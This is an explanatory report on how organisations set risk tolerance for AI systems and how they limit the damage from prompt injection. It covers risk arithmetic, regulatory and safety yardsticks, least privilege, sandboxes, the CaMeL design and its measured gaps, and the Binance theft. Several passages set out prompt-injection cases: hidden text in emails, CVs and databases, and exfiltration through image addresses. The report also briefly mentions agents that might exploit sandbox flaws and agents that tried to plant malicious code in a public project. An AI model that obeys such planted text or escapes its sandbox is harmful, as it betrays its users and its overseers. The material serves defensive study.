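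The organisation also has to base its decisions on the tolerance. The shop might let the agent pay refunds if the estimate is at most $20,000, restrict it to answering questions if the estimate is higher, and switch it off if it discloses another customer's data. NIST's AI framework recommends that when the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, the organisation safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

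After launch, a threshold of two fraudulent refunds in a quarter could trigger a review. If the true rate is 40 a year, the second fraudulent refund will come after about 18 days on average. If the rate is four a year, which the board tolerates, the shop will still reach the threshold by chance in about 26% of quarters. A higher threshold would mean fewer unnecessary reviews but slower warnings. Any threshold works only if the shop discovers which refunds were fraudulent, and a skilful fraud may look like an ordinary refund.

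The shop should also decide in advance when to review the tolerance and the estimate. Once a year is a sensible minimum, but some events should prompt an immediate review, such as a new version of the model, a higher refund limit, access to another database, or a successful attack on another shop that uses the same agent.

### How frontier developers state theirs

Companies that build the most advanced AI models face a similar problem, but the possible losses are much larger. For example, a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon.

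Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers severe, large-scale risks. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. A company that signs the code must define its acceptance criteria, the rules it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, these criteria are tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.

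The company must also add a safety margin for what it may have got wrong, such as tests that missed some of the model's abilities or safeguards that attackers can get around. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and it permits estimates in words or numbers. A company may rate a risk "moderate", or give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. But it must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The shop could usefully state such conditions too, for instance that its estimate holds only while refunds are capped at $5,000.

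In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the code and a similar Californian law. It covers risks of severe harm, including a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources. A model in the highest tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI may treat a model as having reached a new threshold if it can't rule that out.

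OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but its framework doesn't give those levels as numbers. It uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion to define how bad an event must be to count as severe, but sets no numerical limit on how likely such an event may be. It is as if the shop's board had defined a serious loss as $20,000 without saying how often it would tolerate one. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is understandable, since nobody has good data on how often AI-assisted catastrophes happen, but outsiders can then check whether OpenAI followed its procedure more easily than whether the remaining risk is small.

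Responsibility is clearer in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and broader set of safety rules. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group also assesses the residual risk and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The people who want to release the model can therefore overrule the group that assesses its risk, although the board's committee may object.

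The objection that companies can change their risk tolerance when it suits them applies here too. The EU code makes such changes visible to the regulator but doesn't prevent them. Companies may update their frameworks if they record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies can't adjust their tolerance flexibly before a release because the code makes them define their criteria in advance, but that seems too optimistic.

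*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for this is that a second dangerous model adds less risk when people can already use the first. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

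In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to "Critical", the highest threshold for cyberattacks. The timing looks suspicious, but OpenAI did not move the threshold out of Astra's reach, since its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The changes also included new monitoring that added about 20% to the computing required. It is difficult to determine whether the new rules allow more risk than the old ones, because neither framework states the tolerated risk as a number.

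## Why the tolerable level of risk differs from one use to another

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and neither does NIST's catalogue of attacks. The framework describes the acceptable level of risk as "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". NIST tells organisations to follow the rules of their sector or profession where these exist, and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

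Explaining why tolerances differ is easier than saying what level of risk is reasonable. Suppose a marketing agency, an employer and a hospital use the same model. In tests, an instruction hidden in a document makes the model do what the attacker wants 1% of the time, with one try per document. The agency uses the model to draft advertisements, and the employer uses it to sort job applications and choose whom to interview. The hospital uses it to process patients' records and messages and to prepare medication orders, which a pharmacist checks.

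### What changes the risk and what changes the tolerance

The agency can withdraw a manipulated advertisement and apologise, but the hospital can't undo a fatal overdose. The employer could still interview an applicant it wrongly rejected, if it found out in time. Likewise, a wrong order at the hospital does no harm if someone cancels it before a nurse gives the drug.

The uses also differ in how much text comes from strangers. The agency's model mostly processes briefs from staff and clients. The employer's model processes applications, all from strangers with a stake in the result. The hospital's records include referral letters, scanned forms and messages from patients.

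Attackers also need a motive. An applicant may gain a job by spending a minute adding a line of white text to a CV. Hardly anyone gains from altering a stranger's advertisement. In the hospital, a patient who misuses opioids might plant text to get a larger prescription, and an extortionist might threaten to tamper with orders.

The harm then depends on what the model can do without a person's approval. If the hospital let it send orders straight to an automatic dispensing cabinet, the same 1% would harm far more patients. A human check helps only when it catches bad results, and it may catch attacks less often than accidents. A pharmacist will probably notice a dose 100 times too high, but an attacker can choose one that is only twice the correct dose. NIST also warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and often see them as more objective than humans.

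These factors all affect the size of the risk, but how much of it an organisation should tolerate depends partly on what it would lose by not using the system. Suppose slips in ordinary medication orders kill one of the hospital's patients every 20 years, and the model would prevent half of these deaths. That saves 0.025 lives a year on average, so the hospital could sensibly accept a risk from attacks that is smaller than this. But it should compare the model with the best alternative. Conventional software that checks doses might prevent most of the same slips, and nobody can give it instructions by writing to a doctor. The American Civil Liberties Union responded to a 2022 draft of NIST's framework by asking for more guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all, including how to consider alternatives that don't use it.

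The tolerable level of risk should also depend on who bears the harm. The agency bears most of its own losses. The employer loses little when a manipulated application displaces a better one, while the displaced applicant loses a chance at a job and probably never learns why. In the hospital, the patient bears the worst of the harm. If each organisation counted only its own losses, the employer and the hospital would therefore underestimate the harm far more than the agency would.

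### One success rate in three uses

The figures below are invented, apart from the arithmetic.

| | Marketing copy | Job applications | Medication orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts a year | 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Successful attacks at a 1% rate | 0.2 | 10 | 1 |
| Share that human checks miss | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Harmful results a year | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Harm from each | $5,000 to withdraw an advertisement | One interview place lost to a better candidate | A 10% chance of death |
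| Tolerance | $1,000 a year | 20 of 400 interview places a year | One death in 1,000 years |
| Highest tolerable success rate | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |

If 1% of attacks succeed, the agency expects to lose $50 a year, far less than it tolerates. The hospital expects one death every 100 years, which is ten times its limit. The agency could accept an attack success rate 200 times as high as the hospital could, although both use the same model. The employer is within its own limit, but the applicants who lose their places would probably have chosen a lower limit.

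The hospital has reason to set a strict limit, even though the model would prevent 2.5 times as many deaths as attacks would cause. It can count ordinary mistakes, but its figures for attacks are guesses that a single effective attack could prove wrong. If a text that works half the time becomes public, and attackers use it in all 100 attempts, the expected number of deaths rises to 0.5 a year, which is 20 times the number the model prevents.

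### Yardsticks from workplace safety and aviation

Other fields have put numbers on tolerable risk. In its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The tolerable limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. For members of the public it is 1 in 10,000, because others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups.

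HSE justifies the lowest figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Using electricity carries a risk of around 1 in a million a year, and electricity also saves many lives. Between the limits, a business must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which generally means taking further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

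HSE's upper limits rarely decide a case. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. HSE also calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. At major industrial sites, it treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this separate limit on the risk from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. In 2025, HSE said it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

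Aviation regulators require more severe failures to be less likely. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a major failure, which might cause injuries, should happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

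The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the last figure to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents then happened about once in a million flight hours, and the regulator estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore allowed one severe accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. It assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each failure a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

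HSE's limits cover a person's risk over a year, while the FAA's cover one kind of failure over an hour of flight, so they can't be compared without converting them. Neither can be used directly as a limit on an attack success rate, because that rate is only one part of the risk.

### Why accident figures transfer poorly to attacks

The hospital in the example has 20,000 patients and expects 0.01 deaths a year from attacks. Each patient's average risk is 1 in 2 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable if it were the risk of an accident. If attackers learn of an attack text that works half the time and use it 1,000 times in a year, the average risk rises to 1 in 4,000, well above HSE's limit for the public, even though the hospital has changed nothing.

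Accident rates can change too, but discovering that a bolt can fail doesn't make it fail more often. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) notes that adversarial prompts can turn otherwise unlikely failures into probable ones. A hospital that bases its risk estimate on ordinary use can therefore underestimate the risk by several orders of magnitude.

An average also hides the danger to someone an attacker has singled out. If all 100 attempts in the original example target the same patient, that patient's risk of death is about 1%, or 100 times HSE's limit for the public. HSE's guidance for major hazard sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, tells inspectors to consider the hypothetical people at greatest risk. This is a better rule for attacks than averaging over all patients, though the hospital may not know who the likely targets are.

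The very low failure probabilities in aviation often depend on several parts failing independently. If each of two backups has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But an attack that works on one AI model often works on others, so a model and the second model that checks it may fail together. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is.

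The FAA limits its figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and its definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, is more useful against attackers, because designers have to assume the failure will happen and work out what follows. The hospital could likewise assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, then check whether a patient could still get a fatal dose. It can do this without estimating how often attacks succeed.

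### What the law decides in advance

Laws can require an organisation to be stricter than it would choose. The EU's AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include those that filter job applications and many that are part of medical devices. Drafting advertisements is not on the list, so the agency has much more freedom than the employer or the hospital.

Article 9 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The supplier must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has already defined, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead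 the model.

The Act doesn't say what probability is acceptable or what level of robustness is appropriate, so the supplier makes the first judgement about how much risk may remain. The supplier can't ignore applicants' rights, even if it would lose nothing by violating them. The articles mainly bind the supplier. The employer has separate duties, such as following the supplier's instructions and arranging human oversight.

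The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company should check the Act's current text before relying on the original dates.

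Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell such a device must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the sale and provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. These requirements apply to the hospital's model only if it counts as a medical device, which depends partly on whether staff can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

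In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness rather than estimate the probability of an attack, which past data can't reliably predict. This avoids a false estimate of frequency, but the manufacturer still has to decide how hard an attack must be before the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Accuracy against robustness

Making a model harder to attack can make it worse at its ordinary tasks. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust against attacks, while those optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They write that in most cases "there is no mathematically best trade-off".

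Suppose the employer can choose between three versions of its model. Version A judges 95% of ordinary applications correctly, and 5% of attacks on it succeed. For version B the figures are 93% and 1%, and for version C they are 92% and 2%. The employer can reject C, because B is better on both counts. Neither A nor B is better than the other on both, so they lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. The employer can't choose between them by mathematics alone.

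The employer can choose between A and B by deciding how bad each kind of error is. With 20,000 ordinary applications and 1,000 hostile ones a year, B makes 400 more errors on ordinary applications than A but allows 40 fewer successful attacks. B is better only if a successful attack is more than ten times as bad as an error on an ordinary application.

The more robust version isn't always the better choice when the stakes are high. If the hospital had the same choice for 200,000 orders and 100 attacks a year, B would make 4,000 more ordinary errors and prevent only four successful attacks. A successful attack would have to be 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error to justify choosing B. That could be true if pharmacists catch nearly all ordinary errors but miss carefully disguised ones. B also becomes easier to justify if the number of attacks rises.

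The slide set *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) states that it is impossible to maximise all the desirable attributes of an AI system at once. The NIST catalogue says only that it may not be possible. Either way, an organisation shouldn't assume that improving its current system on one attribute would make it worse on another. Anthropic's later classifiers refused fewer harmless questions than the prototype and were probably harder to break than the versions just before them. A supplier who blames poor robustness on an unavoidable trade-off should be able to show that no available version is better on both sides of that trade-off.

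### Who should set the tolerance for harm to others

The employer's limit of 20 interview places and the hospital's limit of one death in 1,000 years both concern harm to people who had no say in choosing those limits. The main dispute about risk tolerance is whether organisations should set such limits themselves.

There are some good arguments for organisations deciding how much risk to tolerate. They know what their systems do and what would be lost without them, and they can revise a limit when a new attack appears, while a law may take years to change. A regulator that set one maximum attack success rate for all uses would be too strict with the agency or too lenient with the hospital. Organisations that have to pay for the damage they cause also have a reason to be careful.

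The last argument is weak when victims can't tell that anything has happened to them. A rejected applicant is unlikely to sue over another candidate's hidden text. The ACLU asked NIST to address the conflict between organisations that want profits and societies in which people differ in how much risk they tolerate. One possible basis for outside limits, which HSE describes, is that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. A company that only compares total costs and benefits has no such upper limit.

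Britain had a similar argument about nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He also found that the public had too little information to understand the basis for nuclear safety regulation. As HSE recounts, he recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could give their opinions on them.

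Letting those affected decide is difficult because applicants have conflicting interests and future patients can't vote on a hospital's software. People may also object to risks that are small on average, and can have good reasons. HSE gives the example of domestic gas, which killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s. Concern persisted partly because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. The tenants' complaint was about who bore the risk and how easily the landlords could have prevented it.

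NIST recommends that a broad set of interested parties inform the decision to deploy an AI system, but a hospital could follow this recommendation by consulting patients and then ignoring them.

HSE's framework suggests a sensible division of responsibility, in which a public authority sets the outer limit for serious harm that organisations impose on others and each organisation weighs costs and benefits within that limit. With AI, an inspector can't verify a claim that attackers will kill fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients a year, but can verify that a pharmacist approves every order for a dangerous drug or that the software rejects doses above a fixed maximum. For severe harms, regulators would therefore probably do better to require specific safeguards than to set a maximum attack success rate.

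Organisations could also be more open about the risk that remains. NIST recommends documenting it, partly so that users know how the system might harm them. This information is more useful to a patient who can ask a doctor to write the order by hand than to an applicant whose only alternative is not to apply.

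## Limiting who can use an AI system and what it can reach

A hospital can limit who may use its AI system, which hinders people who attack through an account. It can also limit what the system can do. This reduces the damage from anyone who takes control of the model, including a stranger who has only sent it an email. For example, if the hospital's software rejects every dose above a fixed maximum, an attacker who fools the model still can't order a larger one.

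### Limiting the users

A provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card or a passport before it opens an account. This mainly hinders people who type jailbreaks or prompt injections themselves, because they can't just open a new account whenever the provider closes one. Attackers get around it with stolen accounts or false papers. Legitimate users lose some privacy, which matters to someone asking a chatbot about a violent partner. People without the right documents can't use the service.

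A provider can restrict the riskiest abilities to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a model with unusually strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. Outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't reach, but they may break into a vetted organisation, bribe one of its employees, or wait for another developer to release a similar model. The restriction also disadvantages defenders outside the programme. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a large bank but be less likely to be admitted.

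Query limits hinder attacks that rely on repeated attempts. With a limit of 20 queries a day, an attacker needs 50 days to make 1,000 attempts, and the developer may fix the weakness during that time. But an attacker with 50 accounts needs only one day, so a query limit depends on identity checks that stop one person from opening many accounts.

The provider could instead suspend any account after five blocked requests. The attacker would then need about 200 accounts for 1,000 tries. However, filters also block harmless requests. The final version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused 0.05% of real queries, and at that rate a company that sends 10,000 queries a day would be suspended about once a day.

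Providers can also withhold details of the model's output, such as probabilities. If a spam filter returns "spam, 51%", the sender knows that a small change may be enough to get the message through. The label "spam" alone reveals much less. Hiding probabilities makes evasion harder. It also hinders attacks that reveal whether a record was in the training data, which work because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. A patient attacker can still work from the labels alone or from a similar model. Legitimate users also lose useful information, such as a clinic that wants a doctor to check every result below 90%.

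None of these measures does much against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

### Limiting what the system can reach

Limits on the system are meant to hold even if an attacker takes over the model. Ordinary software has to enforce them, since a hijacked model could ignore its instructions. The payment cap in the earlier invoice example is one such limit.

The most general principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives two examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email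 and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program with many permissions that acts for someone with few. For example, an insider might ask an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete files, so it destroys the logs. To prevent this, the software has to check the permissions of both the agent and the person making the request. It has to do this at every action, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date an hour later.

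Each agent should also have its own identity and credentials rather than use an employee's login. The company can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. If the credentials expire when the task ends, a thief has minutes rather than months to use a stolen one, but a hijacked agent can still misuse its access while the task is running.

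According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also suggests having a separate program add the credentials to each request, so that the agent never holds them. A hijacked agent then can't reveal the credentials, though it can still send requests through that program.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Between these, an organisation can block all connections except those on a list, and have a person approve any others. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit flaws in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

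Keeping certain abilities apart also helps. An injected instruction can make an assistant leak private data only if the assistant processes text the attacker has written, has access to the data and can send it out. The organisation can prevent the leak by removing any one of these abilities. For example, one agent could read web pages without access to company files, while another works with the files but never processes text from outside.

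Finally, an organisation can require a person to approve an AI agent's actions before they happen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend this for actions that could do great harm or are hard to reverse. They also recommend that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into treating a harmful action, such as sending the company's accounts to a stranger, as routine and therefore not needing approval.

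### One attack on an email assistant

In the earlier example of indirect prompt injection, an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and hidden text in one message makes the assistant forward three invoices to a stranger. The table shows what each limit would change on its own.

| Limit | Effect on the attack | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | For a summary, the assistant may only read this morning's mail, so it can't find older invoices or send anything | The hidden text makes the summary misleading |
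| Own identity and short-lived credentials | The assistant can't open the payroll system with the worker's login, or continue after the task ends | The invoices leave before the credentials expire |
| Sandbox | A version of the attack that tells the assistant to download and run a program fails | The assistant forwards the invoices with its ordinary email tool |
| List of permitted recipients | The mail server rejects the unknown address | The attacker uses the hijacked mailbox of a supplier on the list |
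| Separation of abilities | After reading a stranger's message, the assistant loses access to older mail and to sending | The hidden text makes the summary misleading |
| Human approval | The worker notices the address and refuses | The worker clicks "approve" out of habit |

Least privilege works well here because a summary requires little access. If the worker had instead asked the assistant to reply to urgent emails, the assistant would need permission to send mail, and the other limits would matter more.

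Ways to send data out are also easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant can't send email but can include pictures in its summary. The hidden text could make it add a picture whose web address contains the latest invoice number. When the worker opens the summary, the program displaying it loads the picture and sends the number to the attacker's server. The list of permitted connections therefore has to cover that program as well as the assistant.

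No limit in the table reliably prevents a misleading summary, because the assistant's job is to report what strangers have written. If a message falsely says a supplier has changed its bank account, the worker may pay the wrong person even though the assistant did nothing forbidden.

### How CaMeL enforces limits outside the model

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines several of these limits. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two language models, only one of which processes untrusted text.

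Suppose a worker asks an assistant to send the latest meeting notes to Bob. A planning model receives this request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the notes, looks up Bob's address and sends the notes there. A second model processes untrusted text when the program needs it, for example to summarise the notes. It has no tools and can only return a result. If the notes contain an instruction to send them to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but the program has no step that does so.

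This doesn't protect every detail of the plan. If the worker asks the assistant to send the notes to whoever chaired the meeting, the address has to come from the notes, and an attacker could have changed it. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before every action, ordinary program code checks these labels against the organisation's policy, and it can block the message because the address came from an untrusted document.

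Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated workplace, banking, messaging and travel settings. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. Tallam and Miller work for a security company that proposes additions to the design.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks off and on. They also combined each task with nine attacks. The attack figures below cover only completed runs.

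| Model and set-up | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, checks off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models was enough to stop over 99% of the attacks. The policy checks stopped the rest, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. These figures probably understate the value of the checks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan would never contain the action the attacker needed. For example, an attack that requires a payment fails if the user has asked only for a list of recent transactions. A real attacker would concentrate on the other 47 combinations, where the plan might already include a payment and the attacker only has to change the recipient.

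How much a policy reduces an agent's usefulness may also depend on how strict the policy is. Garby and colleagues built a rival agent that rehearses its plan in a simulated environment and can declare in advance that it will trust certain data. With its checks always on, it completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The test used only 16 tasks, too few for a precise comparison, and the researchers were comparing their own design with a competitor's.

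### Attacks that CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so an attacker who persuades an employee to paste a harmful instruction into the assistant can change the plan itself. CaMeL also can't verify whether a document's content is true, so a false bank account number in a summary can still mislead a reader. Tallam and Miller recommend checking both the initial request and the final output, but this brings back filters that an attacker can try to evade.

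Secrets can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts a website once for every thousand euros in an account, the site's owner can work out the balance by counting the visits. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in the way CaMeL labels data. Suppose a program assumes that a customer is rich, and changes this to "not rich" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, it skips this change, so CaMeL never labels the answer as secret, even though the answer reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the program directly, so such leaks are probably harder to exploit than an ordinary prompt injection.

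Another gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection. They asked the agents to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants' details. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read the applicant database and the third sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider.

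The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added a step that emailed the outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately and having the software reject any instruction that contains data from a tool.

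They then tested each of five models on 949 combinations of task and attack. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none with the fix. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The more useful result is that every attack that got past the individual protections exploited the gap between agents, which the fix closes by design.

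Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection still lowered the completion rate on a separate set of professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the fix lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. The design may therefore reduce completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without data-flow policies, which could have reduced completion further.

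### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

A fixed plan is a weakness when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. If a coding agent finds that a file is missing, it has to change its plan, but the error message it relies on could contain an attacker's instructions. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change. CaMeL's completion rates on AgentDojo may therefore be a poor measure of its usefulness for open-ended work.

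*AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more open-ended tasks. With a static defence, no attack succeeded, but the agents also completed no tasks, so an attack success rate of zero is of little use without the task completion rate. A more flexible defence preserved more of the agents' usefulness than CaMeL did, but still reduced it considerably.

Xiang and colleagues would let the plan change only if a second model approved each change. The second model would receive a short, structured description rather than the raw web page or error message, so an attacker would have much less opportunity to manipulate the second model. The proposal is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that doesn't test a finished system.

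*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against CoDA, a newer design, in AgentDojo tests, even when attackers adapted to it and had repeated tries. However, the test assumed an ideal policy for each task. In practice, someone has to write a policy that permits everything the task needs and nothing an attacker could use, which may be the hardest part of the work.

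### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026; headline sum in Singapore dollars) reports Binance's account of the operation, which began in June. The hackers compromised two software engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money.

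*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Fake interviews and tampered software work without AI, so the theft is weak evidence that better limits on the AI tool alone would have prevented it. But it shows why an organisation should treat an internal AI tool as something an intruder may control.

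An intruder who controls an engineer's computer may not need prompt injection, because they can type requests into any AI tool that accepts them from the engineer. CaMeL would offer little protection, because it treats the user's requests as trusted. Least privilege would still help by restricting what the tool can do for any one engineer. Requiring a second person on a different device to approve large transfers would also help.

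A limit on the speed of withdrawals would also have reduced the loss. The hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft. If separate software had capped withdrawals at $100 million an hour, they could have taken at most about $400 million in that time. However, the cap would have delayed customers making large withdrawals on a busy day. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers.

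### Matching autonomy to risk tolerance

In guidance published in May 2026, the six agencies advise organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They recommend starting with little autonomy and extending it as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. Taken literally, the advice rules out most email assistants, since nearly every mailbox contains something sensitive. The guidance sets no numerical limit for a low-risk task, so each organisation has to decide for itself which tasks qualify.

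The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August is more flexible. It followed a report by the UK AI Security Institute on agents that had misbehaved in tests with open internet access. In one case, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer stopped them. The NCSC advises organisations to choose controls only after deciding how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept. If the consequences of failure would exceed an organisation's risk tolerance, it should add safeguards beyond those built into the model. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that organisations should also regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to their risk tolerance.

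The shop from the earlier example can apply this to its refund agent. It expects 40 successful attacks a year and tolerates an expected loss of $20,000. Suppose it also pays 30,000 refunds a year, a tenth of them over $500. Checking a refund takes a minute, and staff miss 5% of the fraudulent ones.

| What the agent may do alone | Highest expected loss a year | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds of up to $5,000 | $200,000 | None |
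| Pay refunds of up to $500 | $20,000 | 50 hours |
| Only propose refunds | $10,000 | 500 hours |

With a $500 limit, an attacker who always asks for $500 gets $20,000 from 40 successful requests. One who asks for $5,000 each time gets past the staff only twice and collects $10,000. The limit just meets the board's tolerance and saves 450 hours of work compared with checking everything. The shop also has to cap total refunds for each customer and each day, or an attacker could turn one successful email into ten refunds of $500.

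### Lost usefulness and approval fatigue

The table's figures hold only if staff check the 30,000th refund as carefully as the first. They probably won't, because people who approve one harmless request after another tend to stop reading them. If staff who check every refund miss half of the fraudulent ones instead of 5%, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000. That is five times the loss from letting the agent pay small refunds without approval while staff check the large ones carefully. Requiring more approvals can therefore make a system less safe as well as slower.

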